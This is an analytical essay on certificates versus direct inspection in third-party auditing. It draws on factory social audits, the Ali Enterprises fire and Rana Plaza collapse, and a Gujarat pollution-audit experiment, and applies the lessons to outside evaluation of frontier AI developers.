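# Certificates versus direct access in third-party evaluation of AI systems

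## What does a certificate tell you, and what does an inspection tell you?

In third-party evaluation, an outsider examines an organisation on behalf of people who have to rely on the result and cannot easily check for themselves. Clothing brands use it to learn about conditions in the factories that sew for them, and governments use it to enforce labour law. A small field has recently begun to apply it to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. An evaluator can read what the organisation has written about itself, inspect the organisation directly, or do both.

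In every case, the party being examined knows more than the party relying on the examination. A factory manager knows whether the fire exits are locked at night and whether the office keeps a second set of time sheets, but a buyer on another continent does not. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and it harms safe factories as well as buyers. If nobody can tell a safe factory from an unsafe one, the safe factory cannot charge for its extra costs and the unsafe one undercuts it, a process known as adverse selection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI developers, describes the same pattern in AI, where careful developers bear higher safety costs while less careful ones can make similar claims for less money.

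### How a certification works

A certificate is an assessor's statement that an organisation or product met a written standard at the time of the assessment. A typical example is certification to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that Social Accountability International (SAI) established in 1997. According to SAI's *SA8000 Certification*, a factory that wants the certificate first completes an online self-assessment, which costs US$300 and takes 60 to 90 minutes. It then hires an auditing company, called a certification body, and SAI encourages applicants to collect fee quotes from several.

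SAI recognises certificates only from accredited auditing companies, meaning that a higher body has checked their competence to certify against the standard. For SA8000, that body is Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), which SAI lists among its own services. According to SAI's *Apply for SA8000 Accreditation*, SAAS spends about two days on the applicant's documents, watches the applicant's auditors at work on a client's first audit, and then audits the applicant's office. The process takes a year on average, and the accreditation lasts five years, with further checks during that time. Someone who relies on an SA8000 certificate therefore relies on two examinations they normally have not seen, one of the factory and one of the auditing company.

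The factory audit has two stages. Auditors first spend a day or two judging whether the site is ready. They then spend two to ten days, depending on the size of the organisation, checking documents, working practices and records, and interviewing employees. They work from samples, and *Audit Requirements for Accredited Certification Bodies for the SA8000 Program* (Scott, 2020) sets the minimum number of records to review and workers to interview. Samples can miss problems even when everyone is honest. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 5% of a factory's pay records show underpayment and an auditor draws 20 at random. The chance that none of the 20 shows underpayment is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The chance is higher if management picks the records.

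Certifiers that find a breach typically give the site time to correct it and then issue the certificate, as Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) explains. The investigation draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors and 23 supplier and brand representatives, among others. An SA8000 certificate then lasts three years, subject to surveillance visits, typically two a year. The three-year cycle comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems. The accreditation body IAS (2021) summarises the cycle as a two-stage initial audit, surveillance in the first and second years, and recertification in the third. Human Rights Watch found that certificates elsewhere in the industry last from six months to three years.

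SAI is replacing the 2014 edition of SA8000 with a 2026 edition, and SAI (2026) gives certified clients until 31 May 2029 to switch. Until then, two factories can hold valid SA8000 certificates against different texts, so a reader needs to check the edition as well as the name of the standard.

A social audit is similar to certification but looser. It is a private check of a supplier's working conditions against a code of conduct, usually ordered by a buyer or by the supplier. Many social audits produce a list of findings and no certificate. The best known is SMETA, run by the supply-chain platform Sedex. Sedex's *SMETA Audit* describes it as the most widely used social audit in the world and gives two or three days as the illustrative time for one. It rejects a pass/fail model in favour of "continuous improvement", so a buyer who treats a SMETA report as a pass is making that judgement alone.

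### How an inspection works

Most details of state labour inspection are based on a 1947 treaty, the Labour Inspection Convention (No. 81) of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) reprint the treaty and explain good practice. Under the treaty, inspectors are public officials with secure employment and may not hold any interest in the businesses they supervise.

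An inspector first reads the workplace's file, which covers earlier violations, accidents, complaints and the chemicals on site. She then visits the workplace, which the treaty allows her to do at any hour and without notice. She tells the employer she has arrived unless she thinks that would hamper her work. She may question the employer or the staff, alone or before witnesses, demand and copy the records that the law requires the employer to keep, and take away samples of materials. If a worker's complaint prompted the visit, she may not reveal that there was one. When she finds a hazard, she can order changes by a deadline, or measures with immediate effect if the danger is imminent. A follow-up visit checks whether the employer obeyed, and legal proceedings can take place at the same time.

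Private auditors have little of this. They enter because a contract lets them in, and they can only report findings and suggest corrections to whoever paid, as Human Rights Watch points out. (The ILO guidelines, for their part, are not legally binding, and they describe what inspectors ought to be able to do, which is no evidence of what they achieve.)

Visits also differ in how much warning the site gets, whoever sends the visitor. In an announced visit, the site knows the date. In a semi-announced visit, it knows a window of dates, which for Sedex is at least three weeks long. In an unannounced visit, it doesn't know the date beforehand. Both state inspectors and private auditors sometimes announce their visits and sometimes don't. SA8000 certifiers, for example, must use all three kinds of visit within each three-year cycle. SAI says this is to keep the site from altering its normal practices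 before the auditors arrive. Human Rights Watch has documented factories coaching workers, keeping double books and hiding children for the day. The ILO goes further than SAI, holding that visits should as a rule be unannounced and that laws requiring prior notice are incompatible with the treaty.

Sedex's *Updates to SMETA guidance following external consultation* (2025) reports that many suppliers objected when the company proposed to abolish announced audits. They called the change very difficult or unfeasible, often because the personnel staff who hold the paperwork work at another location, and 48% of those who answered by email thought it unworkable in practice. The proposal had considerable support from buyers and auditors, while 46% of webinar participants expected the promised benefits and 47% did not. Sedex kept announced audits, made semi-announced ones the default, and now asks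 anyone who schedules an announced audit to log a reason. The paperwork objection has some merit, because a surprise visit helps auditors catch problems a site could hide overnight, such as a blocked exit or an underage worker on the line, but doesn't give them access to payroll records kept at a distant head office.

Most real checks fall somewhere on a scale between paper and access. Most certificates involve some visit, and most inspections involve reading records. The ILO accepts that an inspector may sometimes not visit the site at all, for instance when the aim is to check documents. The SA8000 self-assessment is near the paper end of the scale, while an investigation that one auditing expert described to Human Rights Watch is near the other. It took 100 staff days at a single Asian manufacturer, covered several factories and dormitories, and included off-site interviews and forensic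 work. It found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. The expert said such investigations are rare and happen when a story reaches the front page or the United States threatens an import ban.

### What a pass is worth

A false pass occurs when a site or system that violates the standard passes the check. How often this happens depends on how many sites or systems violate the standard and how many of those the check catches. The figures that follow are invented.

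Take 1,000 sites, of which 400 violate the standard, and suppose that compliant sites always pass. A weak check catches 30% of the violators, or 120 sites. The other 280 pass along with the 600 compliant ones, so 280 of 880 passing sites, about 32%, are violators. A stronger check catches 80%. Now only 80 violators pass, and they make up 80 of 680, or about 12%. In general, if p is the share of sites that violate and d the share of violators that the check detects,

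share of passing sites that violate = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

| Sites that violate | Violators the check catches | Passing sites that violate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | none | 40% |
| 40% | 30% | 32% |
| 40% | 80% | 12% |
| 10% | 30% | 7% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% |

Passing the weak check lowers the chance that a site is in violation only from 40% to 32%, a small improvement for the price of an audit. In the better-behaved industry, where 10% of sites are in violation, the figure among sites that pass is 7%, but it is low mostly because few sites were in violation to begin with. A low rate of scandal among certified sites is therefore poor evidence that the certificate works.

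Certifiers allow sites time to correct faults, which changes these figures. If all 120 detected violators fix their faults and then pass, all 1,000 sites hold a certificate and 28% of them are still in violation. The check has made 120 workplaces safer, but the certificate no longer distinguishes one site from another. If the 120 fix only their paperwork, the share in violation returns to 40%.

A certificate doesn't show d, and d varies within a single check depending on the type of problem. Auditors can see that a fire extinguisher is missing, but harassment leaves no trace in the files they read. Human Rights Watch cites figures from ELEVATE, an auditing firm that also surveys workers. In Bangladesh, 30% of surveyed workers said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment, while the firm's audits in the same period reported inhumane treatment, a wider category, at a rate of 0.18%.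 One figure counts workers and the other counts audit findings, so their ratio is not a detection rate. Still, such a large gap is hard to explain unless the audits missed nearly all of the harassment, and ELEVATE itself has acknowledged that social audits, as designed, are not suited to finding such abuses. Social auditors had also visited two factories, in Pakistan and Bangladesh, where hundreds of workers died in 2012 and 2013.

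A pass also becomes less reliable over time. Since its 2025 consultation, Sedex no longer accepts a SMETA audit more than 24 months old as a robust assessment of current conditions. An SA8000 certificate lasts three years, though with surveillance visits during that time.

### When violating pays

So far the share of violators has been a fixed number. Checks can also change it, because an employer who expects to be caught may decide to comply. The standard condition from the economics of law enforcement is that violating pays when

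G > q × d × F,

where G is the gain from the violation, q the chance of an inspection, d the chance that the inspection detects the violation, and F the penalty.

In another invented example, a factory saves $50,000 a year by neglecting its wiring, and an inspector comes on average once in five years, so q is 0.2 in any year. If she detects the fault 30% of the time, the penalty has to exceed about $833,000 to make neglect unprofitable. If she detects it 80% of the time, $312,500 is enough. An inspectorate can make up for rare visits with thorough ones, or for small fines with frequent visits, but if any term on the right-hand side is zero, the others have no effect. Convention No. 81 covers each of these terms. Article 16 requires inspection as often and as thoroughly as necessary, which concerns q and d, and Article 18 requires adequate penalties that the state effectively enforces. The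 ILO adds that governments should adjust fines for inflation and collect them.

For a certified site, a visit is nearly certain, so q is close to one. But a site that knows the date can comply just for that day, which lowers d, and F may be no more than the cost of a correction the site should have made anyway. At worst, the site loses its certificate and perhaps a customer as a result.

The condition assumes that employers know the odds and base their calculations on them. But some employers break the rules because they have misunderstood them, and the ILO recommends giving these employers advice or a warning.

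### The same problem at AI companies

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues include systems up to a year behind the state of the art. An external evaluator is an outside person or organization that assesses a company's models or safety practices. Direct access means that the evaluator works with the models, records, systems or staff under assessment, rather than reading the company's account of them.

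With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, roughly as a paying customer can. White-box access lets the evaluator study or modify the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input). Employee-level access lets the evaluator use internal tools, read internal documents and talk to staff almost as freely as an employee can. White-box and employee-level access don't automatically include each other, so an evaluator who has studied the weights may still not know how the company decides that a model is ready for release.

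Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers grant more access, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A company may also use its riskiest systems only internally, where tests of its public products would miss them. Brundage and colleagues don't consider publishing everything a solution, because some of the details would help thieves and attackers. AI systems also change faster than factories do. An SA8000 certificate lasts three years, but they warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

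## Why did factories that had passed audits burn and collapse?

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, a certifier had issued a certificate stating that the whole factory met the SA8000 standard. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,134 workers. Auditors had visited clothing factories there too, but they had written reports for buyers on individual tenants and had not issued certificates. They later said that assessing the building's structure was not their job.

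### Ali Enterprises, a certified factory

The Italian company RINA, accredited by SAAS, issued the certificate but left the site visits to a Pakistani firm called RI&CA. *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs what happened. It was written for the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights network that has filed a complaint against RINA, so it is an opponent's account, though parts rest on statements by SAI. According to SAI, two RI&CA auditors made two visits and spent ten audit days on site. RINA's technical committee approved the result on 3 August 2012, and RINA issued the certificate on 20 August.

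The auditors judged health and safety satisfactory. They described one production unit where there were three, and they left out a wooden mezzanine, visible to anyone entering the block, where many workers died. They recorded two exits on each floor, but after the fire the first and second floors appeared to have had one emergency exit each. RINA produced a certificate for evacuation training that SAI later acknowledged could not have taken place. Kelly and colleagues doubt that the auditors ever entered the building that burned. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, SAI's own inquiry found that the auditors had overlooked falsified documents and had not gained access to parts of the factory. If they did not see those parts, they had no basis for certifying the whole factory.

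Forensic Architecture, a research agency at Goldsmiths, University of London, later reconstructed the course of the fire and the routes workers took trying to escape. It concluded that the factory had violated both SA8000 and Pakistani law, and that a few minor improvements could have saved hundreds of lives.

RINA (2018) disputes the charge, maintaining that the factory complied when the auditors saw it, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards show substantially different conditions. It declined to release the audit report, citing legal reasons. Some conditions can change in two months, since someone can lock a door or stack garments in front of it in a minute, but the number of exits on a floor is harder to explain that way.

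According to Pakistan Today's *Safety Last*, an experienced inspector named Abdulrauf Shaikh examined the factory in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European clothing company that was considering it as a supplier. He found a locked fire exit every time. His last visit was at about the time of RINA's audit, which makes it hard to believe that the exits were in order then and deteriorated later. A former worker, Aleem Ahmed, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory installed fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came, which suggests how the two accounts could both be true. An auditor could have accurately recorded the extinguishers and still certified a factory that had none on other days.

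No published ruling has settled who is right about the audit. In September 2018, a survivors' association, two Pakistani labour organisations and several European groups complained to Italy's national contact point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD's record of the case, both sides accepted mediation and the complainants signed the resulting settlement, but RINA refused to. In its final statement, the Italy National Contact Point (2020) recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture, without admitting liability, and match its checks to the risks of countries and industries such as Pakistani textiles. It also asked to publish the conciliator's report, but RINA did not agree.

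Police first opened a criminal case against the owners and managers over inadequate safety measures, according to Dawn's *State bound to protect life, enforce law, carry out fair probe*. About two and a half years later, prosecutors alleged instead that members of a political party, the Muttahida Qaumi Movement, had set the fire because the owners would not pay 250 million rupees in extortion money. An anti-terrorism court sentenced two men to death. Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted both on 10 June 2026, as Geo News' *SC acquits two death row convicts in Baldia Town factory fire case* (2026) reported. According to the written judgment, as summarised in Usama's *Baldia factory fire case* (2026), the forensic evidence did not prove that anyone had used chemical accelerants. On 7 October 2026, Express News' *سانحہ بلدیہ ٹاؤن* (2026) reported that the court had also dismissed the government's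 petition to review the acquittals.

After fourteen years, nobody has proved how the fire started. The cause has limited bearing on how to judge the certificate, because a locked exit is as deadly in an arson attack as in an electrical fire.

### Rana Plaza, a building with audited tenants

Rana Plaza housed five clothing factories, and at least 29 international brands bought from them. Its builders had not designed it for heavy machinery, and its upper floors violated the original design and building regulations.

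In June 2012 the German auditing company TÜV Rheinland audited one of the tenants, Phantom Apparel, through its Indian branch. The audit took three person-days on site and half a day elsewhere. It followed the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (now amfori BSCI), a business association's scheme that covered subjects such as child labour, freedom of association and workplace health and safety. The audit did not cover the construction or integrity of the building, as both TÜV Rheinland and amfori BSCI said after the collapse. Bureau Veritas, which had audited the tenant New Wave for the Canadian retailer Loblaws, likewise said that building safety was not part of its assignment.

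The defence is accurate in that social auditors are not structural engineers and don't calculate what a column can bear. But as Kelly and colleagues point out, TÜV Rheinland's auditors praised the building's "good construction quality" in their report and recorded that the necessary legal approvals were in place, at a time when workmen were illegally adding floors. A buyer who read the report had good reason to think that someone had checked the building. The auditors also failed to report child labour, which was within their scope and which Kelly and colleagues say was present.

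The gap in scope was known before Rana Plaza. In 2005 the Spectrum factory, in the same part of Dhaka, collapsed and killed 64 workers after its owners put five illegal floors on a four-storey building. Auditors had repeatedly visited Spectrum as well. The BSCI said then that controlling how a factory is built was outside the scope of social audits, and it gave much the same answer eight years later. Bangladeshi garment workers sued Loblaws and Bureau Veritas over Rana Plaza, but a court dismissed the case in 2017, on procedural grounds according to Kelly and colleagues.

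### Why auditors miss violations

At Rana Plaza the fatal defect was outside the scope of the audit, so a longer visit or more honest managers would not have helped. Most other ways audits fail involve violations that the code does cover.

One reason is that auditors had too little time. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that their firms compete on price, and that a supplier who can buy half a day from one firm has little reason to buy three days from another. Auditors with less time interview fewer workers off site and drop leads they would otherwise follow. More audits don't make up for this. Kelly and colleagues list 26 audits that buyers and auditing companies carried out in 2015 at Hansae Vietnam, a complex with nearly 8,500 workers, and none lasted more than two days on site. That October the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group, could not get into the complex, so it interviewed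 workers elsewhere. It reported forced overtime, the firing of pregnant workers and restrictions on using the toilet. A joint investigation with the Fair Labor Association later confirmed these findings and also found extensive wage theft and workers who collapsed from heat and overwork. Because the 26 audits are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the auditors missed all this or reported it to buyers who did nothing.

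Advance notice of an audit gives a factory time to arrange what the auditors will see. Transparentem, a non-profit investigator that interviews workers away from their workplaces and without their employers' knowledge, collected accounts from nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. *Hidden Harm* (2021), its report, found that workers at most of these sites described some form of deception. At almost every site in India and Myanmar, illegally employed adolescents hid on the premises during audits or stayed away on managers' orders. In Malaysia, recruiters coached migrant workers to lie about the fees they had paid for their jobs and gave them inaccurate receipts. That deception began before the workers reached the factory and may also have deceived the factory's managers.

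Transparentem's findings come from investigations, not a survey, so "most worksites" is weak evidence of how common deception is across the industry. Transparentem did not ask every worker a standard set of questions about audits, and many interviews never covered the subject. Three manufacturing groups in India, one factory in Myanmar and one in Malaysia denied the findings.

Transparentem also cites figures from larger samples, which have problems of their own. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, examined more than 40,000 factory audits in 12 countries and found that 45% rested on "unreliable" or "falsified" information, a category that may include poor record-keeping as well as fraud. The Fair Labor Association reported that 40% of the suppliers it audited in one year presented fake wage records. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40% described meeting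 workers who seemed to have been coached, which shows how many auditors have encountered apparent coaching but not how often it happens. None of the three figures measures how often audits wrongly pass factories, but together they make it implausible that only a few factories deceive auditors.

Because auditors rely so heavily on documents, a factory can deceive them by keeping one set of time sheets for itself and another that shows shorter hours and higher pay. Consultants in India and China sell help with this. Some have produced papers for entire teams of workers who did not exist, and some have taken auditors to a "show factory" instead of the one they meant to inspect. Audits can also miss problems without any forgery. Suppliers often pass part of an order to another factory, sometimes without telling the buyer, and an auditor who inspects the supplier thoroughly and honestly learns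 nothing about the factory that made those clothes.

Interviews can fail to expose false records because workers have reasons to support those records. Some told Transparentem they feared that buyers would cancel orders and they would lose their jobs if they did not help cover up violations. Workers interviewed on site also know that managers can see who is interviewed, even if the conversation takes place in a private room. The person who knows most about a violation may therefore lose the most by reporting it, at least in the short run.

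Finally, an audit finding can be true on the day and false soon afterwards, as RINA claims happened at Ali Enterprises. More frequent visits help when the change isn't meant to deceive auditors. But if a factory puts up its fire extinguishers for each audit and then takes them down, each extra visit on a known date will produce another favourable report.

### What a study of 17,000 audits found

Human Rights Watch and Transparentem show how audits go wrong at particular factories, but not how much the result depends on who does the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined this in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, using records that one of the world's largest social auditing companies provided on condition of anonymity. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Garment factories were the largest identified group. Auditors recorded an average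 of 6.5 violations per audit, in categories such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and workplace safety. The researchers left out freedom of association, among other subjects, because auditors interpret it differently from country to country.

The difficulty with such data is that nobody knows how many violations there really were. What an auditor records is roughly the number of violations present multiplied by the share she detects and reports. A high count may mean a bad factory or a good auditor. Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory with itself. In simplified form, their model is

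expected violations recorded = exp(aᵢ + b·x + controls),

where aᵢ is a constant for factory i that absorbs whatever about it does not change, such as its industry, and x describes the audit team. The controls include the year, the number of auditors and how many times the company had audited the factory before. If the same factory gets a higher count from one kind of team than from another, the difference probably lies in the auditing. This holds only if the company doesn't send particular auditors to factories that are getting better or worse. Its managers said that they assigned people by language, availability and the need for one qualified lead auditor.

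| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer (6.2 instead of 6.5) |
| Longest service on the team | More with each year, but by less and less |
| Each additional training course | 0.14 more |
| Graduate degree on the team | No significant difference |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
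| Unannounced audit, compared with announced | 0.2 more, not statistically significant |

The effect of experience peaks at about nine years of service, based on the rounded coefficients. The training effect amounts to about one more recorded violation for a team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses than for a team whose best-trained member had taken two. To explain the other results, Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may look where they looked last time or grow friendly with the managers, and that female workers may speak more openly to women, but their data can't show which of these explanations is correct. They also found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit.

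All of these effects are modest. Rotating auditors and mixing teams costs little and would add perhaps half a violation to an average of 6.5, but it would not have made RI&CA's report on Ali Enterprises accurate. The study also compares audits only with other audits by the same company, so its results would not show if every team missed harassment or relied on the same forged time sheets. The finding on unannounced audits likewise covers only what this company's auditors recorded when they came without warning, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a somewhat larger one.

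### What certifiers and audit bodies reply

SAI denied that the Karachi fire discredited social auditing. It argued that standards, audits and training had improved conditions at thousands of workplaces but "are not a guarantee against poor management, accidents or corruption". Amfori BSCI has also warned against expecting too much of a social audit.

Critics of the Ali Enterprises audit allege that the exits were locked, the alarm wasn't working and the windows were blocked when the auditors came. SA8000 covers health and safety, so the allegation is about what the auditors should have found during their visit. No visit can guarantee that a building won't burn a month later, but that doesn't answer the allegation. The only argument that does is RINA's, that the factory was different on the day of the audit, and the evidence for it is in a report that RINA has not published.

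Short and colleagues' data give some support to the claim that audits improve workplaces. At the average factory, auditors recorded 0.9 fewer violations at the second audit than at the first, 2.2 fewer at the third and 2.8 fewer at the fourth. The model adjusts for the narrower scope of follow-up visits, so scope can't be the whole explanation. Factories may have fixed what the auditors found, or they may have learned what auditors look for. Many of the items auditors check, such as blocked aisles, missing emergency lighting and inadequate first-aid supplies, are plainly visible and often easier to fix than to hide. The reverse may be true of wages and hours. Audits probably improve some visible conditions, but nobody can tell from the auditors' own counts how much of the decline is real.

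Auditing companies also defend their reliance on documents. Carolina Gómez of ALGI, an auditing firm, pointed out to Kelly and colleagues that the international standard for certification bodies requires decisions to be based on objective evidence and free from the influence of other parties. Employers have a legitimate interest in that requirement, because an auditor who accepted every accusation would sometimes condemn an innocent factory. Kelly and colleagues reply that violations of the right to organise seldom leave such evidence, and that workers and managers will give different accounts. Requiring strong proof therefore favours the factory with the tidiest files, even though Transparentem's findings show that tidy files are weak evidence.

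The schemes have changed some of their rules. After the Karachi fire, SAI temporarily stopped new SA8000 certification in Pakistan and made unannounced safety visits compulsory there. It required certifiers to re-examine health and safety at every certified organisation during 2013. It also expanded the standard's provisions on fire and building safety and banned certifiers from subcontracting audits in high-risk countries. RINA could no longer certify in Pakistan, but in 2019 it could still certify everywhere else. These measures address faults in the Ali Enterprises audit, above all the delegation to RI&CA.

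In 2014 Amfori BSCI widened its code to ask factories to see to the stability and safety of their buildings and equipment, including boilers. TÜV Rheinland later spent one day auditing fire and building safety at Multifabs, a factory in Dhaka, and gave it a B for health and safety and a B overall, which meant that no follow-up was necessary. Kelly and colleagues infer from the summary report that the auditors judged the machinery by whether a maintenance schedule existed, which doesn't show whether the machinery was safe. On 3 July 2017 a boiler exploded at the factory and killed 13 people. Engineers working under the Bangladesh Accord, a safety agreement between brands and unions, had published long lists of other hazards there, but boilers were outside their remit.

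Critics disagree about how to respond. Kelly and colleagues want binding rules with penalties for auditors and brands. Human Rights Watch wants lawmakers to stop treating audits as sufficient proof that a company has checked its suppliers. Transparentem is more favourable to auditing and considers it a fundamental part of correcting abuses, since buyers often have no other way to learn about conditions in distant factories. But it also considers an audit distorted by deception worse than none, because it makes abusive factories appear compliant. The owners of Ali Enterprises seem to have used certification this way. Shaikh recalled that when he confronted them about the locked exit and the other violations, they said they were SA8000-certified and did not care whether he passed them. RINA issued its certificate only after the last of his three visits, so they may have been claiming it before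 they had it.

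## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A factory that wants an SA8000 certificate chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor's job is to find the factory's faults, but the factory can hire a different auditor next time. It is hard to show how much this affects audits without knowing what conditions in the factory were really like.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists (2013) report on a two-year experiment that changed how auditors got their work and their pay. They ran it with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure the pollution that industrial plants emit. A second team can check the auditors' readings by measuring again a few days later.

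### Pollution audits before the experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose team spends about a day on site in each of three seasons and samples wastewater and air emissions. The report goes to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can fine or close a plant that breaks the rules.

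The system included safeguards against the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be reapproved every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. These rules did little, judging by prices. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while three visits to a typical textile plant, with laboratory analysis, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that some firms would sell a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, roughly US$200. Many firms can't have been taking all the samples at those prices.

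Nobody involved had much faith in the results. The Board considered the reports too inaccurate for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Because the Board did not follow up on the audits, industry sued to have them abolished, but the suit failed.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. For the 2009 and 2010 audit years, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the ordinary system as controls.

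| | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, unannounced |

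Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, which the researchers call backchecks. They sampled the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor. The colleges never audited plants of this class, and the Board received only summaries, which it could not use to punish any particular plant. A plant therefore had little reason to bribe the college staff.

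Backchecks also determined the bonuses in the second year. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings,

where the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. If an auditor reports 240 units, the backcheck finds 300 and the standard deviation is 100 (invented figures), Δ is −0.6. The researchers averaged the scores over water and air pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

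Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same measurements at a sample of control plants, without warning auditors that this could happen. Those readings show how truthfully auditors reported under the ordinary system.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

In the control group, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the backchecks. Duflo and colleagues estimate that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than much lower readings would have.

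False reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common in the treatment group, a drop of about 80%, to roughly 6%. Relative to the backchecks, auditors' readings were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than in the control group, which reduced underreporting by 50% to 70%.

Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming but not when the backcheck team was. Some of the gap between audit and backcheck readings in the control group may therefore reflect real changes in emissions, since a plant that turns on its filters only for the auditor will produce an accurate low reading and then a high one. This can't explain the difference between the groups, because treatment plants had the same warning and, with a stricter auditor coming, more reason to clean up for the day.

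In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firm was more truthful at plants that had not hired it. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the treatment attracting more honest firms.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. This comparison leaves out plants that a parallel experiment had assigned to more frequent government inspections. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. This fits how the Board used its powers, because the reform raised the chance of detection and the Board already reserved its harshest penalties, which were substantial, for plants far above the limit.

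### Auditors who had access and did not use it

The regulator in Gujarat relied on false reports from auditors who were entitled to visit each plant three times a year and take samples. Giving them more access would have changed little while their income depended on pleasing the plant's operators. The same would be true of a labour inspector who takes bribes, or of an AI evaluator who depends on the company for the next contract.

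An auditor with no reason to lie can still miss problems outside the assignment, such as those in the structure of Rana Plaza. Both problems may have been present at Ali Enterprises. The gaps in access that SAI found explain why the auditors did not know the conditions in parts of the factory, but not why they were willing to approve the whole site.

### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because every treatment plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If the regulator only raised the fee, an auditor could keep the money and still take a side payment from the plant. Backchecks alone would be a weak incentive as long as plants chose their auditors, since plants would keep hiring firms known for leniency. Random assignment would not be enough if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

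The paper's figures support the first of these claims. Proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. Even in the second year, the most accurate auditors earned just 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate. On these averages, a firm that cared only about that year's profit would still have done better by skipping the samples, so the fear of losing future assignments or accreditation probably mattered too. The paper also has some evidence that the bonuses improved accuracy further, but it doesn't come from random assignment.

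A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Until 2011, Italian mayors appointed the auditors of their own municipalities. The national government then began to assign auditors at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that random assignment broke the ties between auditors and mayors, and that municipalities ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. These gains were greatest where the risk of a mayor controlling the auditor had been highest. According to an earlier version of the paper, the reform reached municipalities at different times, so the study could compare those already under the new system with those still waiting. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because municipalities that changed early may have differed in other ways, but its results point in the same direction as those from Gujarat.

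The Italian results also suggest a drawback to random assignment. The gains were larger when the assigned auditor had more expertise, but a random draw may replace a biased expert with an impartial auditor who knows less about the subject.

It is unclear how far the Gujarat result extends. Most of the plants were small or medium-sized textile factories in two regions of one state, and the existing audit system was unusually bad, with audits sold for less than they cost. Pollution is also easy to recheck, because a second team can sample the same outlet ten days later. In workplace audits, a second team can't observe last month's harassment, and workers coached for one interview may give the same answers in the next. When a measurement can't be repeated, a regulator can still assign auditors at random and pay them from a central pool, but it has no comparable way to reward accuracy.

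### Who pays for social audits

The best figures for labour conditions come from Short and colleagues' study of nearly 17,000 social audits. When the supplier or an intermediary such as an agent or licensee paid, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations than when the buyer paid (5.9 per audit instead of 6.5).

This is weaker evidence than an experiment because payment was not assigned at random. The study was about the make-up of audit teams and included payment only as a control. A factory may have improved at about the time it began to pay, and there were no backchecks to show whether it had. The finding is more credible because buyers nearly always decided who paid, and interviews indicated that their decision did not depend on the supplier's attitude or record.

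The buyers' control over the choice of auditor may also have kept the effect small. Plants in Gujarat both chose and paid their auditors, while most suppliers in this data probably paid an auditor that the buyer had approved. If so, the 8% reflects the effect of paying an auditor with little say in choosing it, and can't be used to predict what happens when a supplier does both.

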